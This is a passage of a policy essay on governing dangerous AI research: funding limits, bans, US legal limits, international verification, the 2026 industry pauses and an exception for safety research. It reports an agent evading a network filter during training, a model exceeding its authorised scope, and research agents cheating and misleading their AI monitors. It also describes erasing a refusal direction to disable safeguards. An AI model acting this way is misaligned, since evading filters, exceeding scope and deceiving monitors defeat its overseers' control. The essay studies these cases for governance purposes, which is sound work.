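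The harm from a false alarm depends just as much on what happens after the flag. If a flag leads to a second meeting, a team loses some weeks. If it leads to a ban, the world could have lost AlphaFold. A board can therefore be very quick to ask for more information, but it should want much better evidence before it forbids anything. The burden of review still adds up when every decision is mild. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study in which nine sites exchanged over 15,000 pages about ethics approval. The procedures never changed substantially, and no participant came to harm. Because the study carried minimal risk, its good outcome is weak evidence about review of dangerous work, but it shows how much paperwork review of harmless work can require.

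The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm first harms the applicants, who know about it and can complain. It also harms people who would have used the results, such as patients waiting for a treatment, who will usually never hear of the project. A miss puts everyone at risk, including people in countries with no say in the board's decisions and people not yet born.

A board could become too lenient, because refused applicants would protest every month, while a mistaken approval might take years to show. Medical committees have at least some pressure to be strict, because an injured volunteer is identifiable and might sue. An AI board would have no comparable reminder until it was perhaps too late to learn from one. Its rules would have to make up for that, for instance by letting a minority of members send a proposal to further review, while still requiring a majority and written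 reasons for a ban.

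## Funding limits and bans

Yampolskiy and Fox offer a scale of responses to projects that a review board judges dangerous, from supervision through funding limits to partial and complete bans. They do not explain how a board would choose among these or who would enforce the choice. The measures differ in severity and in how much state power they require.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | What researchers may still do | What the state needs |
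|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The whole project, under observation | A right to see records and computers, and staff who understand them |
| Funding limit | The whole project, with somebody else's money | Control of the grants, and a definition that grant officers can apply |
| Partial ban | Whatever falls outside the banned methods, scale or uses | A statute, inspectors, penalties, and a definition that holds up in court |
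| Complete ban | Nothing in the potentially general class | All of the above, a way to find hidden work, and agreement with other states |

Supervision is the mildest measure for researchers, but a company can refuse to admit observers unless a law requires it to. Observers who cannot stop the work also need to be backed by one of the stricter measures.

A partial ban could let a team continue its small experiments but forbid it from training a larger model or connecting the system to the internet. For most flagged projects this would be more proportionate than a complete ban, and it suits a board that reviews projects in stages. Someone would still have to decide which work to prohibit in each project and check that the team complied.

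A complete ban on research into general AI is harder to write now than it was in 2012. A government could have banned it then without affecting any product in use. A ban today would have to specify whether companies may keep running, updating and selling their existing general-purpose models.

Funding limits are the easiest measure for a government, because an agency can often decline to pay for research without a new law. Their effect depends on who pays for the research.

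### Public money and private money

Companies now pay for nearly all of the most expensive AI research. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. The US National Science Foundation, which supports much of the country's academic computer science, has had a budget of about $9 billion a year for all the sciences it covers, or about one-eightieth of the four companies' planned spending.

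The two sums are not directly comparable, because capital spending goes mostly on data centres and chips, many of which serve ordinary customers, while the foundation pays for salaries and students. But if only 5 per cent of the planned spending supported AI experiments and training, that would be about $36 billion, or four times the foundation's budget. A government that withdrew every public grant for AI would hardly slow the largest developers.

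Funding limits could still restrict some research that a compute threshold misses. A university group with a new learning method may depend on a grant for its salaries, so a funder could stop the work by withholding the money. The group's members could then take the idea to a company, which would probably pay them better. The transformer was developed at Google, so no public funder could have stopped it by withholding a grant.

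To limit private finance, a government needs a law that restricts what companies may buy or build. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced such a bill on 25 March 2026. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) lists conditions that go well beyond safety, including a share of the economic gains for workers and no increase in electricity prices.

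A moratorium on data centres would limit the scale of future training without anyone having to classify projects. It would therefore hold back weather models and medical tools along with general AI, which makes it poorly suited to a review board. Owners of existing data centres could also keep operating them, with fewer new competitors.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The closest real test of a funding limit comes from virology. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for disputed gain-of-function experiments, those that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding, including private funding, to pause voluntarily.

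The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later made exceptions for ten of them. The category clearly covered more than officials wanted to stop. The initial decisions were not necessarily mistakes, though, because the rules allowed exceptions for work that public health urgently required.

The health department ended the pause that month and replaced it with a review of individual projects. Funding officers had to refer a proposal to a special panel if they reasonably anticipated that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Such research may be rare, or the officers may have read the category narrowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that the rules did not define "reasonably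 anticipated". An AI board would depend just as heavily on whoever decided which proposals it saw.

One disputed case also shows how much a funder relies on its grantees to report their own results. In 2016 NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, continue work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. As a condition, the researchers had to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge, but either way NIH learned about the experiment from the grantee it was supposed to be checking. NIH also said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have become it.

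President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 was stricter. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended funding for the rest until new rules were ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order covers far more than three viruses, and *Science* reported that summer that NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing the new rules. The resulting policy is the one with an independent review board and attestations from researchers.

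The order also told officials to find ways to govern research that receives no federal money, and to propose legislation where they lacked the authority. Private research is a marginal gap in the oversight of virology, but it includes most frontier AI research.

Nobody can tell from this history whether funding limits made a pandemic less likely, because serious laboratory accidents are rare and the stopped projects left no results to examine. The pause does show that a government can quickly halt a class of research it funds, and that officials will then spend years arguing about what belongs in the class.

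### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Recent proposals for a complete ban mostly concern superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on its development. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement does not specify which research the ban would cover or who would decide that scientists agreed.

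Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since drafted a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

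The sponsors have described the AI they would ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of the statement issued when they introduced the bill, limits the term to systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

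The first definition would ban a machine that equalled people at everything but surpassed them at nothing, while the second would allow it, subject to approval. The first is close to the usual definition of AGI, so it would permanently forbid the research that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a board to restrict. The phrase about easy modification would also cover weaker models that need only better tools or a little more training.

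Both versions have an alternative test that covers any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This test avoids having to separate narrow systems from general ones, because a sufficiently dangerous hacking system would meet it even if it were narrow. But nobody can safely demonstrate that a system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer it from tests of lesser abilities.

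The new department would have a broader role than a proposal board. It would monitor advanced systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. Casar adds that the bill would immediately halt work on AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". Companies already delegate part of their research to AI systems, so the department would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

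Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk explains in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that companies could face a "corporate death penalty", under which the government would permanently dissolve them. A five-year loss of grants looks mild in comparison. Such penalties might deter even a very rich company, but they make an unclear definition more harmful, since a firm could be dissolved for misjudging whether the law covered its work.

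The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, although the Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. Less drastic measures have wider support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill the same month to prohibit superintelligence. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

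### How inspectors would enforce a research ban

The American bill's published summaries focus on AI systems, while the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website covers enforcement of a ban on research itself in more detail. Article IX would require each country to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what the treaty restricts, and punishes violations in proportion to their severity. International inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies.

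This approach assumes that the people who matter are few enough to watch. A note to the article cites David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of computing power to develop a leading model. Inspectors could follow that many people, but the estimate covers only those Luan would trust with such large resources, and a much larger group could invent a method that makes training cheaper. A list of former researchers would not include a graduate student with a good idea or an AI system that did research.

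Tracking people's whereabouts because of work that was legal when they did it is also a severe intrusion. The same notes describe a gentler precedent. The International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to dismantle Soviet weapons of mass destruction, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar programme for AI researchers would be expensive because they earn much higher salaries, but it would give them a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

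### Licences and secrecy under US law

Mark and Scher compare two ways the United States could restrict AI. Under approval regulation, a developer would need a licence to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it. They model this on the regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Under research classification, the government would declare certain findings secret and punish people who disclosed them. A board that reviewed training runs would resemble approval regulation, while one that tried to stop ideas from spreading would need something like research classification.

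Secrecy is much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms that people write and discuss. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, an academic who challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. A federal court accepted in 1996 that he was communicating ideas through his code, but the Supreme Court never settled the question. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because they are instructions to a machine and engineers don't discuss them number by number.

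An order that forbids publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much of the information.

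Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI comparable to that of a nuclear bomb. The government could now cite the break-ins of 2026, but the damage was reparable and nobody caused it by publishing a paper. A judge would have even more trouble seeing immediate danger in a proposal for research that nobody has done.

Licensing is a milder kind of prior restraint, and courts accept it under certain conditions:

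- The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- Applicants must be able to go to court.
- The government must justify a refusal.

Yampolskiy's board would have trouble meeting the first condition, because "could lead to AGI" is far from a clear standard. The last condition conflicts with the cautious procedures that suit a rare and extreme danger. A panel that refused a project because the applicants had not proved it narrow would be putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. It could still send such projects to a full review, provided the review did not take too long.

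The kind of danger matters too. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid an organisation to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts might also accept limits on AI that could help build a biological weapon, but they warn that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. Loss of control is Yampolskiy and Fox's main reason for restricting research, and it is therefore among the hardest reasons to use in an American court.

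These rules make it easiest to adopt the measures that are least useful against small projects. A government could probably require a licence for a huge training run, because that is more like operating a plant than giving a lecture. It would face much stronger objections if it tried to suppress a small team's new training method.

### Rules that arrive too late

No US agency has the power to license AI research in general, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to grant it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, but its purpose is to increase the supply of important goods, and a court might well reject its use to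 hold a technology back.

Once it had the power, the agency would still need time to write its rules. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review an important draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex, and the final version can need another 90 days of review. These steps alone can take 240 days for an ordinary rule and 360 for a complex one. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by about half in 240 days and by about two-thirds in 360, so a threshold could be badly out of date by the day it took effect.

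The agency would need further clearance before it could ask ten or more developers the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, apparently because their total omits the final 60-day review. A board that wanted to add a question, for example about stored notes or AI-run experiments, might wait most of a year.

Congress could exempt the agency from these procedures. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 survey by the Government Accountability Office found that about a third of rules appeared without advance notice. Relying on that exception is risky. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a judge blocked the government's mask requirement for public transport partly because officials had used the exception improperly.

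If Congress gave a board broad discretion to judge each project, the board could respond quickly to new methods, but applicants would not know the standard in advance and could challenge it as a restraint on speech. Detailed rules would answer that objection but would need constant revision. A workable statute would probably set the criteria and let the agency update numerical thresholds on a short timetable.

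### Would the work move elsewhere?

The fourth premise in the case for a board is that a ban would lower the danger. Unless it does, even a lawful and well-enforced ban isn't worthwhile. Soon after Yampolskiy and Fox's paper appeared, a reader in an online discussion objected that barriers to research help ensure that others get there first, and asked who would make sure that such a powerful body was trustworthy.

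The legal scholar John McGinnis had made a similar argument in 2010. As Sotala and colleagues summarise it, he opposed government regulation of AGI partly because of the risk of an arms race, and wanted the state to fund safe AGI projects instead. They also cite Kaushal and Nolan, who argued in 2015 that any project willing to get around the rules would gain a speed advantage. Goertzel and Pitt thought that a ban that states systematically violated could be worse than no ban, because it would shift development to countries that cared less about safety.

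An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that careful developers have a 70 per cent chance of building general AI first and careless ones have a 30 per cent chance. If the careful developers win, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If the careless ones win, it is 20 per cent. The overall risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

Now suppose that a ban binds only the careful developers, and each side's chance of winning becomes 50 per cent:

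0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

The ban has increased the total risk, unless it also delays general AI long enough for safety research to reduce the risk on both sides by at least 24 per cent, which would bring the total back to 9.5. If the ban slowed everybody equally, the odds would stay at 70 to 30 and any progress on safety would lower the total. The objection is therefore strong against a ban in one country but weak against one that covers all the leading developers.

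A domestic ban can also reduce the danger by easing competition between companies. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the economist James Miller's point that companies, like states, race each other. The more developers there are, the more each is tempted to take a risk because somebody else might take it first. A licensing system that left fewer competitors might let the remaining ones be more careful, even if it did nothing about foreign rivals. But it would also put a powerful technology in fewer hands.

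History supports the objection less than people sometimes assume. Mark and Scher describe how physicists, led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers in 1940 that would have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper showed that graphite could serve as the moderator in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Secrecy can therefore hold back a rival, but the physicists kept working on the bomb themselves, and they were lucky that the Germans made a mistake. Their success supports keeping results from competitors, which is the opposite of a mutual halt.

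### Verification and agreement

McGinnis feared that researchers could build AGI in a garage, where no inspector would see it. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar whom Sotala and colleagues cite, replied in 2015 that governments and large corporations were playing a growing part in AI, which made it easier to regulate. The spending plans for 2026 strongly support Scherer on the largest models, because nobody can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

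Small research projects are still as hard to find as McGinnis supposed, because nobody knows how to detect every cluster of a few chips. An agreement on large training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a ban on new methods. Even so, an idea developed in secret does limited harm as long as nobody can use it at scale without being noticed, though better methods would keep lowering the scale needed to do harm.

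States may also refuse inspections that could reveal military or commercial secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, to use machine inspectors that could see everything but report only violations. Both sides would need to trust the machines, so the proposal depends on some of the safety research that the agreement is supposed to allow time for.

Distrust could be dangerous in itself. Miller thought that most states would break a treaty if they could do so undetected, and that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to stop its rival from winning. This is an argument against a treaty nobody can check, but it applies equally to an open race, in which the losing side would have the same fear and no inspectors to reassure it.

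Sanders compares an agreement with China to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty gives some reason to think such an agreement is politically possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do. It is less helpful as a model for inspection, because inspectors can count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, while the closest equivalent in AI is the chip.

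Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made general AI seem obviously possible. They feared that development would then finish before the negotiations did. If they are right, governments should agree on inspection methods before they agree on limits, so that negotiating those methods would not delay a later ban.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies' restrictions on their own work in 2026 offer some evidence about what a pause can do. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and had held back its largest planned run. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press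 Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These decisions show that a leading company can sometimes stop. They also suggest that Sanders's office overstated its case in early September when it said no company had taken meaningful steps to back up its promises to pause. But OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the September incident, which happened after training had resumed with stronger controls. A pause helps only if developers use the time to fix what went wrong, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done so.

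Rivals kept developing models in the meantime. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's broadest pause. Google must have been developing the model for months, so the announcement doesn't show that the pause helped it. A gap of a few weeks is too short to show whether work moves from a restricted developer to an unrestricted one.

In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, and Semafor reported that it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Amodei's position is what one would expect from the displacement objection,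 because a company may be willing to slow down with its competitors but not to fall behind them. A common rule would remove that reason for hurrying, at least among the companies it covered.

The US government has declined to impose binding limits. CBS News quoted Trump in late September as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The voluntary accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September provides for internal controls and outside auditors. An order from June also set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. California has been more willing to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

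The United States and China agreed after their September summit to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government has accepted a limit on research or training. The channel could still be useful, because it would give both governments some practice in sharing sensitive information before they have to decide whether to trust each other's inspectors.

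## The exception for safety research

Both versions of the proposal would allow research on controlling general AI. Yampolskiy and Fox would encourage it, provided its risks are not "incommensurate with the potential benefits".

The exception affects only projects that the board would otherwise restrict. A study of why a spam filter makes mistakes is narrow, so it needs no exception. Yampolskiy and Fox meant safety measures "for AGI architectures", and people who design or test those have to do work close to what the board is trying to prevent.

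The board classifies a project by asking where it could lead, but to apply the exception it must also judge whether the project will remove more danger than it adds. It can't decide this from the subject of the research alone, and Yampolskiy and Fox give no standard for the comparison. If a project might help prevent extinction, almost any lesser risk seems proportionate, but if it might also help cause extinction, the board has to compare two probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

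Encouraging safety research also takes money, so a board without a budget could only allow it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Shane Legg, co-author of the definition of universal intelligence, to fund safe AGI research as venture capitalists fund companies. The funder would back promising teams and drop those that made no significant progress.

### Differential technological progress

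Differential technological progress, a principle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, could guide the second judgement. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that review boards could help apply it. In AI, the aim is to learn how to build safe superhuman systems before anyone can build unsafe ones.

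An example with invented numbers shows why a real contribution to safety is not enough. Suppose that capability researchers will produce a dangerous system in 10 years and that safety researchers will learn to control it in 12, which leaves two years of danger. A project that saves three years of safety work and one year of capability work closes the gap, because both then finish in year 9. If the project instead saves one year of safety work and two years of capability work, the gap widens to three years, from year 8 to year 11.

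Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people often don't know which kinds of progress to speed up. Better communication networks could make AGI more dangerous by letting it reach more machines. But if nearly everything is connected by the time AGI arrives anyway, further improvements might mainly make the networks harder to attack.

They report a similar disagreement about AGI itself. Some researchers consider developing it dangerous until the philosophical problems of safe design are solved. Goertzel and Pitt argued for investing early, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress slow. Their argument was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because companies have since built more powerful hardware.

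### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and became a standard way to make commercial products. A team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Dario Amodei, introduced the modern version in 2017 to train systems for goals that engineers cannot write down precisely. People compare two samples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that model predicts people will prefer. The team used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

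OpenAI later applied RLHF to GPT-3. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those from the original model with 175 billion. Later that year it used RLHF for ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field. Chatbots might have succeeded without RLHF, since training on written examples of good answers also helps, so it is unclear how much of this investment and competition RLHF caused.

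A board would probably have approved the 2017 project, and with good reason, because it addressed a real safety problem and the experiments were small. Even in 2022, testing for gains in capability might not have changed the decision, because OpenAI found that the method lowered scores on several standard language tests until the team adjusted the training. RLHF attracted the investment by making models much more useful, though not necessarily more knowledgeable.

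### What *Safetywashing* measured

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether tests of AI safety measure anything other than general capability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. It gave each model a single capability score.
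3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). A figure of 100 per cent means the same order, and −100 per cent means the reverse.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly adds little information. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40 per cent as low. In every row of the table, a higher test score means a safer model.

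| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Fair decisions across age, gender and race | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
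| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on those tests and call this progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On the tests with negative figures, more capable models did worse, which is a different problem.

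The study compares different models, so it shows that capable models tend to do well on many safety tests. It does not show that a project which improves a safety score also makes a model more capable. A team could teach one model to avoid misconceptions and leave its other abilities unchanged. The study gives a review board good reason to distrust a high safety score as proof of a project's benefit, but it doesn't measure how much safety research speeds up capability research.

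Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how new safety tests correlate with capability and, where possible, to avoid that correlation. Ren and a larger team followed this advice in 2025 with MASK, an honesty test that compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements without pressure. Larger models scored higher on factual knowledge but not on honesty. Tests designed for the purpose can therefore separate at least some safety properties from capability.

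### Four ways to draw the exception

The board could exempt any project whose purpose is safety. This rule is close to the 2012 wording and simple to apply, but applicants can easily claim a safety purpose. RLHF shows that even a sincere purpose doesn't reliably predict the results.

With a **list of permitted topics**, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally) or resistance to attack, a panel would rely less on the applicant's description. But a topic can be too broad to be informative. Ren and colleagues looked at two common scores for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent and the other at 20.1 per cent. They conclude that verbal arguments about a research area don't reliably show what its tests measure.

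The board could instead require a **measured effect**, meaning tests showing that a method improves safety without improving capability. This rule comes closest to the 2012 condition. However, like an experiment on transfer, it requires someone to do a little of the research first, and the tests might miss whatever makes the method valuable to a developer.

Finally, the board could confine safety work to **existing models**. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, and researchers would not have to build anything more powerful. The rule would need a fixed cutoff date, since otherwise a company could train a new model and call it an existing one. It would also need a limit on further training, which can make an old model much more capable.

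The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website combines several of these approaches. Article VIII restricts research by its effect on AI capability or efficiency and contains no exception for safety, so a safety method that also made training cheaper would fall under it. Other articles make some room:

- Countries may make voluntary contributions for research on interpretability and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.
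- Anybody may carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval.
- Developers may train existing models further, up to 10^23 FLOP, but must report any run above 10^22.
- Two-thirds of the treaty's executive council may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the general limit of 10^24 FLOP, if the agency's head considers them safe.

The last provision covers self-driving vehicles and medical technology as well, so safety research gets no preference over other useful work.

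Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a new safety method that needed a medium-sized training run would first have to be added to the list of approved methods. One condition they suggest for lifting the halt is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving problems. The halt might never end if the exception for safety research were too narrow to produce that record.

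### An interpretability study and a proof

A team might want to study how an existing chat model represents its decision to refuse a harmful request. All four rules would allow this study because the team would only examine the model. Andy Arditi and colleagues did such a study in 2024 and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. Engineers can strengthen that direction to make a model refuse more reliably, or erase it to stop the model refusing.

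*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents have already combined the finding with further training to make models more resistant to attack. The board would still be right to allow the original study, but it could reasonably ask the team to consult it before publishing a method for removing safeguards.

A mathematical proof is harder to classify. Yampolskiy and Fox want each generation of a self-improving system to prove that the next one is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, may make this impossible. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. A machine that reasons within such a system may therefore be unable to prove that a successor is safe if the successor reasons the same way, because it would first have to prove that this reasoning is reliable.

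Suppose a mathematician proposes to work on a proof that would get around this obstacle. The purpose is safety, and a list of topics could include such work. But the proof concerns systems that nobody has built, so there is no effect to measure under the measured-effect rule, and the existing-models rule doesn't fit. Under Article VIII, officials might even restrict the work as research on AI outside machine learning.

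The proof could also increase the danger, since it would show that a machine's goals last but not that they are good. It might make developers more willing to build self-improving machines. But Yampolskiy and Fox expect such a machine to protect its goals anyway, so the proof would do little to help a harmful one, and it would give careful designers a way to check that the goals last. The board should probably allow the work.

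### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work with Anthropic, built a system in which general-purpose models do safety research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one fault, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could then see the others' results and try again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

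The score was based on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test. A model that rose from 40 per cent to 70, for example, achieved half of the possible 60-point improvement. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve the results on every test.

The best-scoring methods improved the models for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

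The experiment also had something like a small review board. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and AI monitors checked the code against the rules and the description. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, including eight in which the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the eight reached the top three, but the monitors could have missed others. A board that receives proposals from AI systems should read the code as well as the description.

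The four rules lead to different results here. The purpose is safety, and most lists would include the topic. Under the measured-effect rule, a board would need to know about gains in capability as well as losses, but the experiment screened only for losses. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that raised them. That makes sense for a developer, who doesn't want safety measures to reduce capability.

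The main experiments used small published models, so the existing-models rule would allow them. They would also fall below the treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Half an hour on one such chip is at most about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so 1,601 such runs would total less than a third of the threshold.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The existing-models rule would forbid this experiment if the fixed date came before Opus 4.8.

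| Rule | Interpretability study | Goal-stability proof | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Permitted topics | Allow | Allow, if the list includes theory | Allow |
| Measured effect | Allow: no model changes | No answer | No answer until somebody tests for gains |
| Existing models | Allow | No answer | Allow on old models, forbid on new ones |

None of the rules covers who does the research, which is the most important feature of the third case. Much the same agents could probably do capability research if someone gave them a test of programming ability instead of a test of honesty. The board should therefore treat the automated system as its own project, separate from the faults it corrects.

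Success on these tasks is also weak evidence of success on harder ones. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and they acknowledge that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people cannot easily check. Even without sabotage, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents noticed. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next system safe, and a board that counted such research as a benefit would make the same mistake.

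Combining the rules would work better than using any one alone. The board could freely allow safety work that uses models from before a fixed date and stays within a compute limit. It could require any project that trains a model to test for gains as well as losses. The full board would review theory and automated research. A safety purpose would be necessary for the exception but not sufficient.

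### Is the exception a loophole?

Critics could object that every ambitious laboratory would relabel its research as safety research. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this already happens. People assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research, companies present better capability as responsible development, and applicants adjust their language to suit funders. The temptation would grow if a project's approval depended on the label.

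This objection is serious against a rule based on purpose, but weaker against one that requires applicants to show how their method affects capability. The board could also keep monitoring a project after approving it. The auditors in Article IX of the treaty are meant partly for projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, as many safety projects are. They could tell the board if a team started reporting efficiency gains and stopped testing for safety.

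The exception would still let some capability gains through. Refusing every safety project that might produce one would be worse, because it would also stop much of the work needed to control existing systems.

### Does safety research need advanced systems?

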